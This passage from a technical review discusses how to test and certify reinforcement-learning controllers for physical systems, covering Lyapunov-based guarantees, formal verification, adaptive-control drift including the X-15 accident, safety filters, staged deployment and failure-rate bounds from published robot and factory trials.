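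A chaotic loop may still work, since a robot can swing its arms unpredictably and never fall. But one test run is then a poor guide to the next. Young and Pugeault first tried training Dreamer with a penalty for predicted futures that spread apart. This cut the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 on a standing task, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 on walking, and the exponent rose on swinging up a pole.

### GIFT

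Their later method removes the free dimensions from the reward. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, train a policy as usual, run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keep the run with the highest return as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward that ignores the original task:

r = 1 / (1 + (2.38·d)²)

To compute d, the program finds the point on the reference run closest to the current observation, then measures how far the next observation is from the next point on the run. The reward is 1 when d is 0, 0.95 when d is 0.1, and 0.15 when d is 1. Every measured variable contributes to d, so a deviation in any of them lowers the reward.

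The table shows results before and after this extra training, from three training runs per entry. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Task | SAC exponent | SAC return | PPO exponent | PPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.066 → 0.005 | 976 → 974 | 0.046 → 0.053 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker, run | 0.084 → 0.011 | 759 → 735 | 0.107 → 0.064 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.065 → 0.006 | 937 → 962 | 0.012 → 0.004 | 84 → 13 |
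| Humanoid, walk | 0.192 → 0.003 | 920 → 940 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid, run | 0.206 → 0.004 | 282 → 346 | 0.010 → 0.006 | 12 → 8 |

*GIFT* reports that the exponent λ fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034 with the extra training, but gives no unit. The 2024 paper measured λ over environment steps, and divergence after about 50 steps fits that unit, so *GIFT*'s figures are probably per step too. If so, a disturbance of 0.0001 grows to size 1 in ln(10,000)/λ = 9.21/λ steps. That is 48 steps before the extra training and about 2,700 after it, well beyond the end of a 1,000-step run.

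Young and Pugeault report that the exponent fell by about an order of magnitude for both algorithms. This is right for SAC, where it fell by a factor of 8 to 56, but wrong for PPO. The PPO walker's exponent did not improve on the walking task, and the PPO humanoids never learned their tasks. The humanoids' exponents were low from the start, possibly because a robot lying on the floor is quite predictable. The experiment had no comparison policy trained for the same extra time on the original reward, so longer training may explain part of the increase in SAC's return.

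All the exponents are still above zero, though the smallest ones may not differ meaningfully from it. A perfectly regular gait has a largest exponent of zero, because a robot that starts slightly ahead in its stride stays slightly ahead. If a disturbance grows 30-fold once and then stops growing, its average exponential growth rate over 1,000 steps is also 0.0034 per step.

Exponents measure only how tiny disturbances grow or shrink. With its action limited to 0.5, the example plant has an exponent of −0.90 from every start inside 2.5, but this value does not reveal that a push beyond that range would destabilize the plant. The exponent therefore cannot establish the "global" stabilization in GIFT's full name, *Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning*. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the policy may converge poorly from starts unlike those used to choose the reference run.

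### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

Another approach builds the reward on a control Lyapunov function, which here means a function V that some available action can always shrink by a fixed fraction, α. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames use a cost that adds V itself to a penalty for V falling more slowly than the designer wants.

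The proof is short. Suppose that the cost of a step is V, and that some rule shrinks V by the fraction α every time. With a discount factor of γ, the total cost of that rule is at most

V·[ 1 + γ(1 − α) + γ²(1 − α)² + … ] = V / (1 − γ(1 − α))

The optimal cost J* can't be higher than V/(1 − γ(1 − α)), where V is the cost of the current step. Since J* equals V plus γ times the next state's J*, the next J* is at most (1 − α) times the present one. J* is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy, whatever the discount.

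This argument does not depend on the second term, the penalty for a slow decrease. The penalty may well help training, but the theorem is not evidence that it does.

Practical rewards also penalize control effort, and the guarantee then holds only if that penalty is small enough. For the example plant with penalty x² + R·u² and γ = 0.8, the same reasoning guarantees stability for R up to about 9. The earlier calculation showed that the loop is stable up to R = 100, so the condition is sufficient but very conservative.

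The guarantee is weaker for a trained policy. If its actions always stay within some distance of the optimal ones, the state ends up near the target instead of exactly on it, but nobody knows that distance for a large network. Olkin, Compton and Ames used PPO to train a policy for a simple plant whose state is a position and a speed, and its trajectories stayed within the predicted bound from 2,000 starting states. A humanoid trained with the same kind of reward converged from standing to a steady walk. The proof does not yet cover the humanoid's contacts with the ground, the limits of what a network can represent, or the random actions PPO uses in training.

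### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

Han and colleagues try to prove stability from recorded data, without a model of the plant. They record M runs of T steps each and compute the average change in a learned function L. If L falls by enough on average, their theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the loop is stable:

1 − exp( −2M·[ (ε − 2b₁·T^(g−1)) / b₂ ]² )

Here ε is the average fall in L after subtracting a small multiple of the squared distance from the target. The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on how large L can get, and g, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the plant settles into its long-run behaviour. The theorem assumes that such long-run behaviour exists, that g is known, and that the starting states cover a neighbourhood of the target. It also requires runs long enough that ε is at least b₁/T^(1−g).

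This last condition is impossible to meet. The changes in L along a run add up to its final value minus its starting value. Since L always stays between 0 and b₁, it can't fall by more than b₁ over a run of T steps, so the average fall ε can't exceed b₁/T. But the condition requires a larger average fall, because b₁/T^(1−g) is larger than b₁/T. The theorem as stated therefore cannot certify any controller. With the settings listed for the experiment, it would also require runs of more than 50,000 steps, while training used 250.

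The learning algorithm can still be useful without the guarantee. On a simulated cart with a pole, it brought the cart to rest in the plotted runs, while the standard method it extends left the cart off target and the pole swinging.

The calculation used earlier for training runs without a failure does work here. If 1,000 independent runs from random starting states all return to the target, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 0.3 per cent of such starts fail. This bounds the failure rate but does not prove stability, and it holds only for the distribution of starting states and the run length used in the test.

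### Formal verification

Formal verification checks the Lyapunov conditions throughout a region, not just at sampled points. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this for a V that is a neural network. The network's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so they divide the state space into flat-sided pieces, and V is linear within each piece.

1. The program finds all the regions.
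2. It checks that V is positive at their corners, apart from the target. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, so this covers every point.
3. Within each region the slope of V is constant. The program multiplies it by the plant's equations of motion and proves that the result is negative throughout, splitting the region into smaller pieces where necessary.
4. If it finds a violation, it adds that state to the training data, retrains V and starts again.

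The check leaves out a tiny box around the target, extending 0.000001 in each direction. Other methods leave out more, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that some certificates prove stability only outside a neighbourhood of the target.

| Plant | State variables | Neural controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 11 s |
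| Two-link arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 53 min |
| Epidemic model | 10 | None | 77 s |

The arm was the largest plant with a neural controller in this comparison. The three rival tools failed to certify it; two ran out of time and one hit an error. The epidemic model shows that the number of variables is not the only difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

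Larger examples come with other simplifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A small network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so a proof covers that network and not the physical quadrotor. Other work may have gone somewhat further, but a humanoid with 29 joints has 58 state variables for the joint angles and speeds alone. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and V together and then enlarges the certified region, but leaves higher dimensions to future work.

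A trajectory can leave a certified box while V falls, so the box may not be a region of attraction. For example, when the delayed loop from earlier starts at x(t) = 1 and x(t−1) = 0, V drops from 1 to 0.794, but the next state is 1.2, outside a box that ends at 1. The loop is certain to return only from states where V is below some level c, with c small enough that all such states fit inside the box. In this example, c is 0.434.

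This guaranteed region can be smaller than the true one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verified a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, and its simulations suggested that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers.

### When the model leaves something out

A proof about a model need not hold for the plant. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, show this with a simulated flexible arm that has 40 state variables and balances upright. Only one of its bending motions is unstable. They trained two compressed models of the arm on 2,000 two-second recordings, then designed a linear-quadratic regulator for each. The first model was trained to reconstruct the arm's full state many steps ahead, and its controller brought the arm upright.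 The second was trained only to predict its own compressed state. It left out the unstable motion, so the arm looked stable in the model, and under its controller the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

Lutkus and colleagues count Dreamer among the methods that reconstruct and TD-MPC2 among those that don't. But TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards and returns, which may force it to keep the unstable motion, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way.

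Researchers in adaptive control disputed the same problem in the 1980s. By the end of the 1970s, they had proved that several controllers that adjust their own gains were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how far its output can lag behind its input at high frequencies. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when the designer doesn't know it. Their plant behaved almost exactly like the controller's one-variable model, but it also had a fast, well-damped part that the model left out, which died away 15 times as quickly.

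They found that the loop could fail in two ways. When the command contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, where the loop's response lagged by half a cycle, the adaptation reinforced the error and the loop became unstable within 20 seconds. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not make it unstable. The second failure was slower and harder to avoid. With a constant command and a small sine wave disturbing the output, the plant seemed to settle, but one gain kept drifting for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable. Every disturbance frequency they tried, including zero (a constant offset), caused this drift.

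The example plant reproduces the drift if a constant push of 0.1 acts on it and the controller raises K by 0.1·x² at every step, so that it pushes harder as long as there is any error. With K starting at 0.794, the state initially settles near 0.168. Because the error never vanishes, K keeps rising, and after about 2,600 steps it passes 2.2 and the loop becomes unstable. By then the error has shrunk to 0.05, so the controller appears to perform best just before it fails. Halving the push makes the drift take four times as long but does not stop it. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance.

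Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the methods criticised, replied in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command can't determine two gains separately, so they can drift along a line of equally good combinations. Åström recommended monitoring whether the command varies enough to learn from and, if it doesn't, adding small test signals or stopping adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that variation helps, but warned that it has to be at low frequencies and that the loop may still tolerate only a very small modelling error. Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) published a joint result the same year, in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

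Another reply was to limit the gains. In the example, a cap of K = 1.5 keeps the loop stable and leaves an error of 0.077. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that such a limit keeps all signals bounded for any command, for a class of one-variable plants that includes Rohrs's. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to the target, because bounded signals can still be large.

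The same problem arises with neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive loop is stable if the part of the plant missing from the model stays below a threshold. A larger network can shrink the missing part, but it can also lower the threshold. A controller that keeps learning on the plant, like PO4AO on the telescope, can drift in this way, while a policy with frozen weights can't.

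### What each guarantee assumes

| Evidence | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A Lyapunov function checked by hand | Every start below a certain level of V | Exact equations for the plant and a full measurement of its state |
| A control-Lyapunov reward | The optimal policy, near the target | A known V, a small enough charge for effort, and training that comes close to the optimum |
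| Formal verification | The trained network itself | Exact equations, with any disturbance, noise or delay included in them |
| A proof for an adaptive controller | A controller that keeps changing | A limit on what the model leaves out, often with limits on the gains |
| Many runs without a failure | The share of starts that fail | An accurate simulator, long enough runs, and starts like those in use |
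| A low Lyapunov exponent | The response to tiny disturbances | Typical starting states, and no guarantee even then |

Formal verification is the only one of these methods that proves anything about a particular trained network without further assumptions about its training. It also requires the most exact knowledge of the plant, and a team with that knowledge may be able to use a conventional controller instead.

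### An order of tests

For a plant too large to verify, it makes sense to run the cheapest tests first and go back to training when one fails.

1. **Long runs.** Freeze the weights, switch off exploration noise, and run the policy at least ten times as long as a training episode. Log every state variable, including those missing from the reward, and look for slow growth.
2. **Small disturbances at the target.** Change each state variable slightly, record the state one step later, and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. They must all be smaller than 1 in size. For a walking robot, compare the same moment in successive strides and leave out the distance travelled.
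3. **The largest Lyapunov exponent.** Measure it over 1,000 steps from many starts. Convert it into the time that a typical sensor error takes to become dangerous.
4. **The region of attraction.** Start further and further from the target, in many directions and with realistic disturbances, until runs fail. Runs near the edge need extra time. Check how often the actuators are at their limits, because the edge is often where they run out of force.
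5. **A changed plant.** Repeat the fourth test with different masses, friction and delays, since the loop's margins depend on the model being right.
6. **A search for the worst case.** Use an optimiser to look for starts and pushes that make the policy fail, because random tests can miss a small dangerous region. If the plant has only a few state variables, fit a V and try to verify it formally.
7. **Drift, for controllers that keep learning.** Hold the command constant, add a small steady disturbance, and watch the controller's parameters as well as the plant's output for as long as practical.

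The fourth test usually gives the most useful number, because a team can compare it with the largest disturbance they expect. If the region is too small, a safety filter can sometimes keep the plant inside it.

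## Running the controller on a real system

Simulated tests cannot show everything a policy will do on the plant, so it makes sense to hand over control in stages.

### A staged release

The first stage is offline replay, in which the team feeds recorded measurements to the policy and compares its actions with the old controller's. This finds software faults, such as a reversed sign or a sensor in the wrong units, without risk to the plant. It reveals little about stability, because the recorded states resulted from the old controller's actions, not the new policy's. Suppose the old controller of the example plant uses K = 0.794 and the new one uses K = 0.1. In replay, the new actions are an eighth of the size of the old ones and look gentle, but on the plant they would let the state grow by 10 per cent a step.

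In the second stage, often called shadow running, the policy computes actions from live measurements, but only the old controller's actions reach the plant. This stage also tests timing and sensor dropouts. A policy with memory needs extra care. For example, under a constant push of 0.1, the old rule leaves the state at 0.168. If the new rule also subtracts 0.1 times the running sum of the error, that sum keeps growing because the new rule's actions can't remove the offset. After 1,000 steps, the new rule computes an action of about −17, so the team has to reset the memory at the handover.

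The third stage gives the policy limited authority. One way is to keep the old controller running and let the policy add a correction of at most c. On the example plant, the correction can do no more harm than a push of size c, which by itself can hold the state at most c/(1 − 0.406) = 1.68c from the target. With c = 0.05, that distance is at most 0.084, even if the policy outputs nonsense. The same limit prevents a good policy from improving much on the old controller.

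A team can also restrict which decisions the policy makes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The policy chose which heat sources to run, which of two temperature settings to use for them, and when to charge the heat store. The existing controllers still operated the pumps and valves.

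In the last stage, the policy has full control of its task, with a fallback ready. In Darmstadt, the old rule-based controller takes over if the temperature in the buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C during production. The policy resumes when the temperature is back in range.

A fallback has to take over while it can still bring the plant back under control. Suppose the example plant's actuator cannot push harder than 0.1, so that no controller can bring back a state beyond 0.5. A faulty policy that pushes outwards at full force takes the state from 0.079 to 0.194, 0.333 and 0.5 in three steps. If switching to the fallback takes three steps, the alarm has to go off by the time the state reaches 0.079. Switching in time is much easier in a heating network, which changes over minutes.

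### Timing

An action takes effect some time after the measurement it is based on. The table shows which gains K keep the example plant stable if u = −Kx uses a delayed measurement and the actuator has no limit.

| Delay in steps | Stable gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

Left alone, this plant doubles its distance from the target in just under four steps, so no rule of this form can control it if the delay is much longer than that. A policy that stores its recent actions can estimate the present state and tolerate more delay.

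The controller in *Microsecond-latency feedback at a particle accelerator by online reinforcement learning on hardware* (Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues, 2026) had to respond within microseconds. In the Karlsruhe accelerator mentioned earlier, an electron bunch circles the ring about 2.7 million times a second and, after a kick, swings from side to side about 700,000 times a second. The policy is a small network with up to 16 hidden units that takes the bunch's last eight positions and sets the strength of a corrective kick. The control loop has a latency of 2.8 microseconds, during which the bunch swings back and forth about twice. The delay is workable because the swing is regular enough to predict from eight positions.

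The fast chip runs only the policy and records the measurements and actions. A computer in the control room calculates the rewards afterwards, updates the policy with PPO and loads the new weights. Each trial lasts 2,048 turns, or less than 0.8 milliseconds, so that it ends before a bad policy can lose the beam. The first policy, which was random, made the swinging worse.

An ordinary processor may be fast enough on average but occasionally late. Unpredictable delays are harder to design for than constant ones, so the team used a chip with fixed timing and padded smaller networks with zeros to make every network take the same time to run.

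All the trained networks damped the swing faster than the conventional filter. But Scomparin and colleagues had tuned that filter by hand. They acknowledge that it was probably not optimal and expect that more tuning could make it as fast as the networks. The paper's abstract calls the networks and the filter comparable, which seems the fairer summary.

Large models can be too slow to control a robot directly. In *PICA* (2026), a large general model called Astra controlled a small robot arm at about 0.35 steps a second, or about three seconds per step, which is fast enough for stacking blocks but too slow for balancing. A smaller policy that used Astra for only some of the steps ran at 12.6 steps a second. It succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, against 26 for Astra alone, a difference too small to mean much.

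Another remedy is to compress the policy. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot-arm policy that refines each action in ten passes, then trained a one-pass version to imitate it. This cut the time to fold a box from 45.6 to 41.4 seconds. A compressed policy needs its own tests, however. On one of their eight tasks, they considered the one-pass version too sensitive to noise to run safely.

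### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and changes only those that would take the system out of a safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter works independently of the policy, so it can filter the actions of any network.

The safe set must be one the plant can stay in, which is a stronger requirement than obeying the limits now. Suppose the example plant, with the same weak actuator, must never go beyond x = 1. A state of 0.95 is within the limit, but even at full force the next state is 1.04. The largest starting state from which the plant can stay within the limit for one step is 0.917. For two steps it is 0.847, for three it is 0.789, and the sequence converges to 0.5, the furthest state the actuator can hold.

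Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this backward calculation on a grid of states. It finds nearly the largest possible safe set, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion.

A control barrier function b is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the example plant, b(x) = 0.5 − |x| works. The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

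b(next state) ≥ (1 − c)·b(x)

where c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. With c = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set. At x = 0.45, a proposed action of +0.02 would lead to 0.56, so the filter replaces it with −0.04, which leads to exactly 0.5. With c = 0.5, the next state can be at most 0.475 and the action becomes −0.065. A proposed action of −0.07 passes unchanged in both cases. This check takes very little computation, but finding a valid b for a nonlinear plant is generally difficult.

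A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set because it plans a way back to that set. It accepts an action if some sequence of later actions would keep the plant within its limits and end in the set. If the set is every state within 0.1 of the target, a five-step plan covers states within 0.34, a ten-step plan covers 0.44 and a twenty-step plan covers 0.49. Like MPC, the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step. Model predictive shielding is simpler because it only simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state. It switches to that policy if the simulated run would break a limit.

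None of these filters ensures that a policy achieves its objective. If a policy always pushes outwards, the barrier filter with c = 1 eventually holds the example plant at 0.5 with the actuator at full force, leaving no spare force.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The filter predicts the next state from a model and a measurement, and either can be wrong. Suppose the true a is 1.3 instead of 1.2. At x = 0.45 the filter still outputs −0.04, and the next state is 0.545. From there the state grows even at full force. Full force would not have stopped the growth from 0.45 either, because with a = 1.3 the actuator can hold only states up to 0.333.

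A sensor that reads 0.05 too low does similar damage. If the state is 0.5, the filter works with 0.45, and its action of −0.04 moves the state to 0.56. A sensor stuck at zero is worse, because the filter passes every action the actuator can deliver. An independent sensor, or a check that readings change as the model predicts, can catch this fault.

Robust filters allow for errors up to a stated size. If an unknown push of up to 0.02 may act at each step, the safe set shrinks to states within 0.4 of the target. Schoellig and colleagues stress that safety guarantees like this one hold only under their assumptions, which here include that no push exceeds 0.02.

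An error larger than expected can also put the plant outside the safe set, where no allowed action satisfies the filter's condition. A soft constraint penalizes violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, so the filter can still return the least harmful action.

### Wear and drift

A plant may stop matching its model within months, and the safety margin can disappear long before everyday performance suffers. Suppose the example plant's actuator wears until it delivers only 80 per cent of the requested force. The rule u = −0.794x now multiplies the state by 0.565 a step instead of 0.406, which hardly anyone would notice. But the worn actuator can hold only states up to 0.4, while a filter that uses the old model still permits states up to 0.5.

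Monitoring the model's prediction errors is a way to find this earlier. The error is

e(t) = x(t+1) − 1.2·x(t) − u(t)

With a sound actuator, e consists only of outside disturbances, but the worn one adds −0.2·u(t), so a line fitted to e against u has a slope of −0.2. If random pushes keep the plant moving, about 240 steps of data put that slope three standard errors from zero. The test doesn't distinguish a worn actuator from a change in a, but either is a reason to investigate. If the plant barely moves, the data contain very little information about the slope, and the team may need the small test signals that Åström recommended for adaptive controllers.

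Operators can also record how often the safety filter intervenes and how often measurements leave the range covered in training, since a rise in either suggests unfamiliar conditions.

For tasks such as picking up objects, no simple equation predicts the next measurement, so *Foresight* (2026) uses a learned world model to detect failures. It tests this detector with four policies on two kinds of real robot arm. Those policies succeeded in 8 per cent of trials on one task and 65 per cent on another, so the trials included many failures. A factory would want to monitor the kind of policy that fails once in a thousand trials, which would give the detector very few.

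### The X-15 accident

A controller that adjusts itself can follow a changing plant, but it can also make a bad situation worse. On 15 November 1967, an American X-15 rocket plane with adaptive flight control crashed, killing its pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, and the only one up to the time of the review.

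One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller raised its gains until signs of instability appeared, then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as possible throughout a flight, and pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

On the example plant, the same scheme would drive K towards 2.2. At K = 2.1, the loop is stable, but it becomes unstable if the actuator is 5 per cent stronger than expected. At K = 0.794, the loop stays stable until the actuator is more than two and a half times as strong as expected. An aircraft's control surfaces become more effective in this way as it descends into denser air.

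Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, sparks in the motor of a scientific experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and later went into a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

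Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain, and switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, but apparently forgot under an extreme workload. Barshi and colleagues place much of the blame on earlier problems, namely an experiment that nobody had tested for high altitude and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that all was well.

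Dydek and colleagues emphasize the adaptation itself more. In their simulation, the electrical fault removed 80 per cent of the effect of one control surface, and the MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof could. However, they assumed the 80 per cent figure, and with the MH-96 their simulated aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas the real one did. The NASA reconstruction is more convincing about what broke the aircraft, though in both accounts the MH-96 prevented a recovery from the dive.

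The fallback depended on an overloaded pilot remembering a switch, so an automatic one would have been safer. NASA (2015) reports that analysts explained the limit cycle with describing functions, a method from the early twentieth century for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. One of them warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the limit cycle.

NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive addition that raises the gain when the tracking error is large and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion on more than 100 trajectories.

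### Frozen weights or continued learning

The test results for a policy with frozen weights remain valid as long as the plant stays the same, and the policy may tolerate some change. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), one frozen policy followed its target on four simulated versions of the plasma, though its largest deviation from the target was 6 mm on one version and 37 mm on another.

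The plant may eventually change too much for the trained controller. Lademann and colleagues list worn equipment, new components and new electricity tariffs as reasons to update the simulator and train again, usually with a new search for good settings.

Sometimes an engineer can correct for a change in the system without retraining the controller. At Karlsruhe, the position signal shrinks as the beam loses electrons, which lowers the effective gain of any fixed controller. Retraining corrected for this over a 20 per cent fall in current, but Scomparin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the signal by the current would also work.

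For most plants, a sensible compromise is to collect data while the controller runs, retrain offline and treat the result as a new release that goes through all the stages again. Continuous learning suits plants that change faster than this cycle can be completed, if a bad action does little damage and a separate safeguard limits the controller.

### What failure-free running proves

Before moving to the next stage, a team has to decide how much successful running is enough. The calculation used earlier for training runs without a failure applies here too. After n independent trials without one, the highest plausible failure rate p, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

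(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. Fifty successes in a row therefore rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1 per cent. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The X-15 with the MH-96 was lost on its 65th flight. After 64 flights without a loss, the rule gives an upper bound of just under 5 per cent on the chance of losing the aircraft on the next one, so the accident was consistent with the earlier record.

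Lei and colleagues report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks and two versions of the policy. Pooled together, these results suggest a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent, but most combinations of task and version had only 50 trials, so the upper bound for each of those is about 6 per cent. A combination that failed one time in twenty would still have an 8 per cent chance of succeeding in all 50. The strongest result is for folding towels, with 250 successes in 250 trials and an upper bound of 1.2 per cent.

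The bound also applies only to the tested conditions. When the same team changed the objects, surfaces or surroundings without retraining, the success rate averaged 90 per cent over six variations. A robot from the project made juice in a shopping mall for seven hours without a failure. If failures come at a constant rate, this shows only that they average at least 2.3 hours apart.

The table applies the exact calculation to several published results, including one from the 96-robot project described below.

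| Result | Failures | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei, towel folding, one-pass policy | 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| Lei, box folding, one-pass policy | 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 96-robot project, packing a phone | 2 | 120 | 5.2% |
| *PICA*, policy that calls Astra | 2 | 30 | 20% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do this in about four months of continuous running if their failures are independent, but a shared software fault or a heatwave can stop them all at once. Strictly, any change to the weights restarts the count, so this evidence never accumulates for a controller that keeps learning.

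### Field records from 2025 and 2026

Lademann and colleagues compared the learned policy with the rule-based controller for the Darmstadt factory over 90 simulated days and three real days. Their study is one of the few records of a learned controller running on a real system that come from outside a company.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
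| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The policy cut costs by 18 per cent in simulation, but on the real system it raised them by 4 per cent and delivered cooler water. The team had calibrated the simulator to within 6 per cent of measured energy use, but several fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which often means the model has the wrong form. The policy also never switched on one of the two engines that generate heat and power, and it kept charging and discharging the heat store without taking advantage of cheap electricity. The team thinks the missing price and demand forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor all contributed to the poor results.

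Three days are too few to determine which controller is better, and the real runs began from different temperatures, but the system did run stably. The result contrasts with the savings at commercial cooling plants described earlier, and both show that only a test on the plant can determine whether a learned controller saves energy.

In robotics, most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) summarises a company release about 96 robots that learned from each other's successes. After the training, two robots that had not taken part in it failed in 15 of 600 trials over five tasks. During data collection, 22 of the 96 robots broke down, some more than once, for a total of 30 breakdowns in 9,834 episodes, or about one per 330. A factory therefore has to plan for hardware failures as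 well as mistakes by the policy. The breakdowns reduced running time by only 1.3 per cent, because the training system carried on without the broken robots.

Other companies don't report the numbers needed to bound the failure rate. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that practice on real robots raised the success rate for lifting a container with two arms from 78 to 99 per cent, but doesn't give the number of trials. The true failure rate could be almost 5 per cent if the 99 per cent came from 100 trials, or 1.7 per cent if it came from 1,000. AgiBot (2025) claims a 100 per cent completion rate on a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, without stating the trials or hours.

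Humanoid also cites Figure's record from a BMW factory, where robots worked for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and handled over 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. This shows endurance, but we can't calculate a failure rate because the summary doesn't include how often the robots failed or needed help.

### Certification

None of these factory reports mentions a safety certificate for the learned policy itself. Regulators have so far found policies that have finished learning easier to handle. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes systems that learn before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers machine-learning components with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. An outside body must assess these components,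 because the manufacturer's own declaration that they comply is not enough.

Both approaches favour the arrangement used in Darmstadt, where the learned policy is used to lower costs and conventional code enforces the temperature limits. An assessor can then examine the limits and the fallback without understanding the network. This works only if the fallback can return the plant to a safe state after anything the policy might do, which is realistic for a hot-water tank but much harder for a walking robot, which falls if its power is cut.
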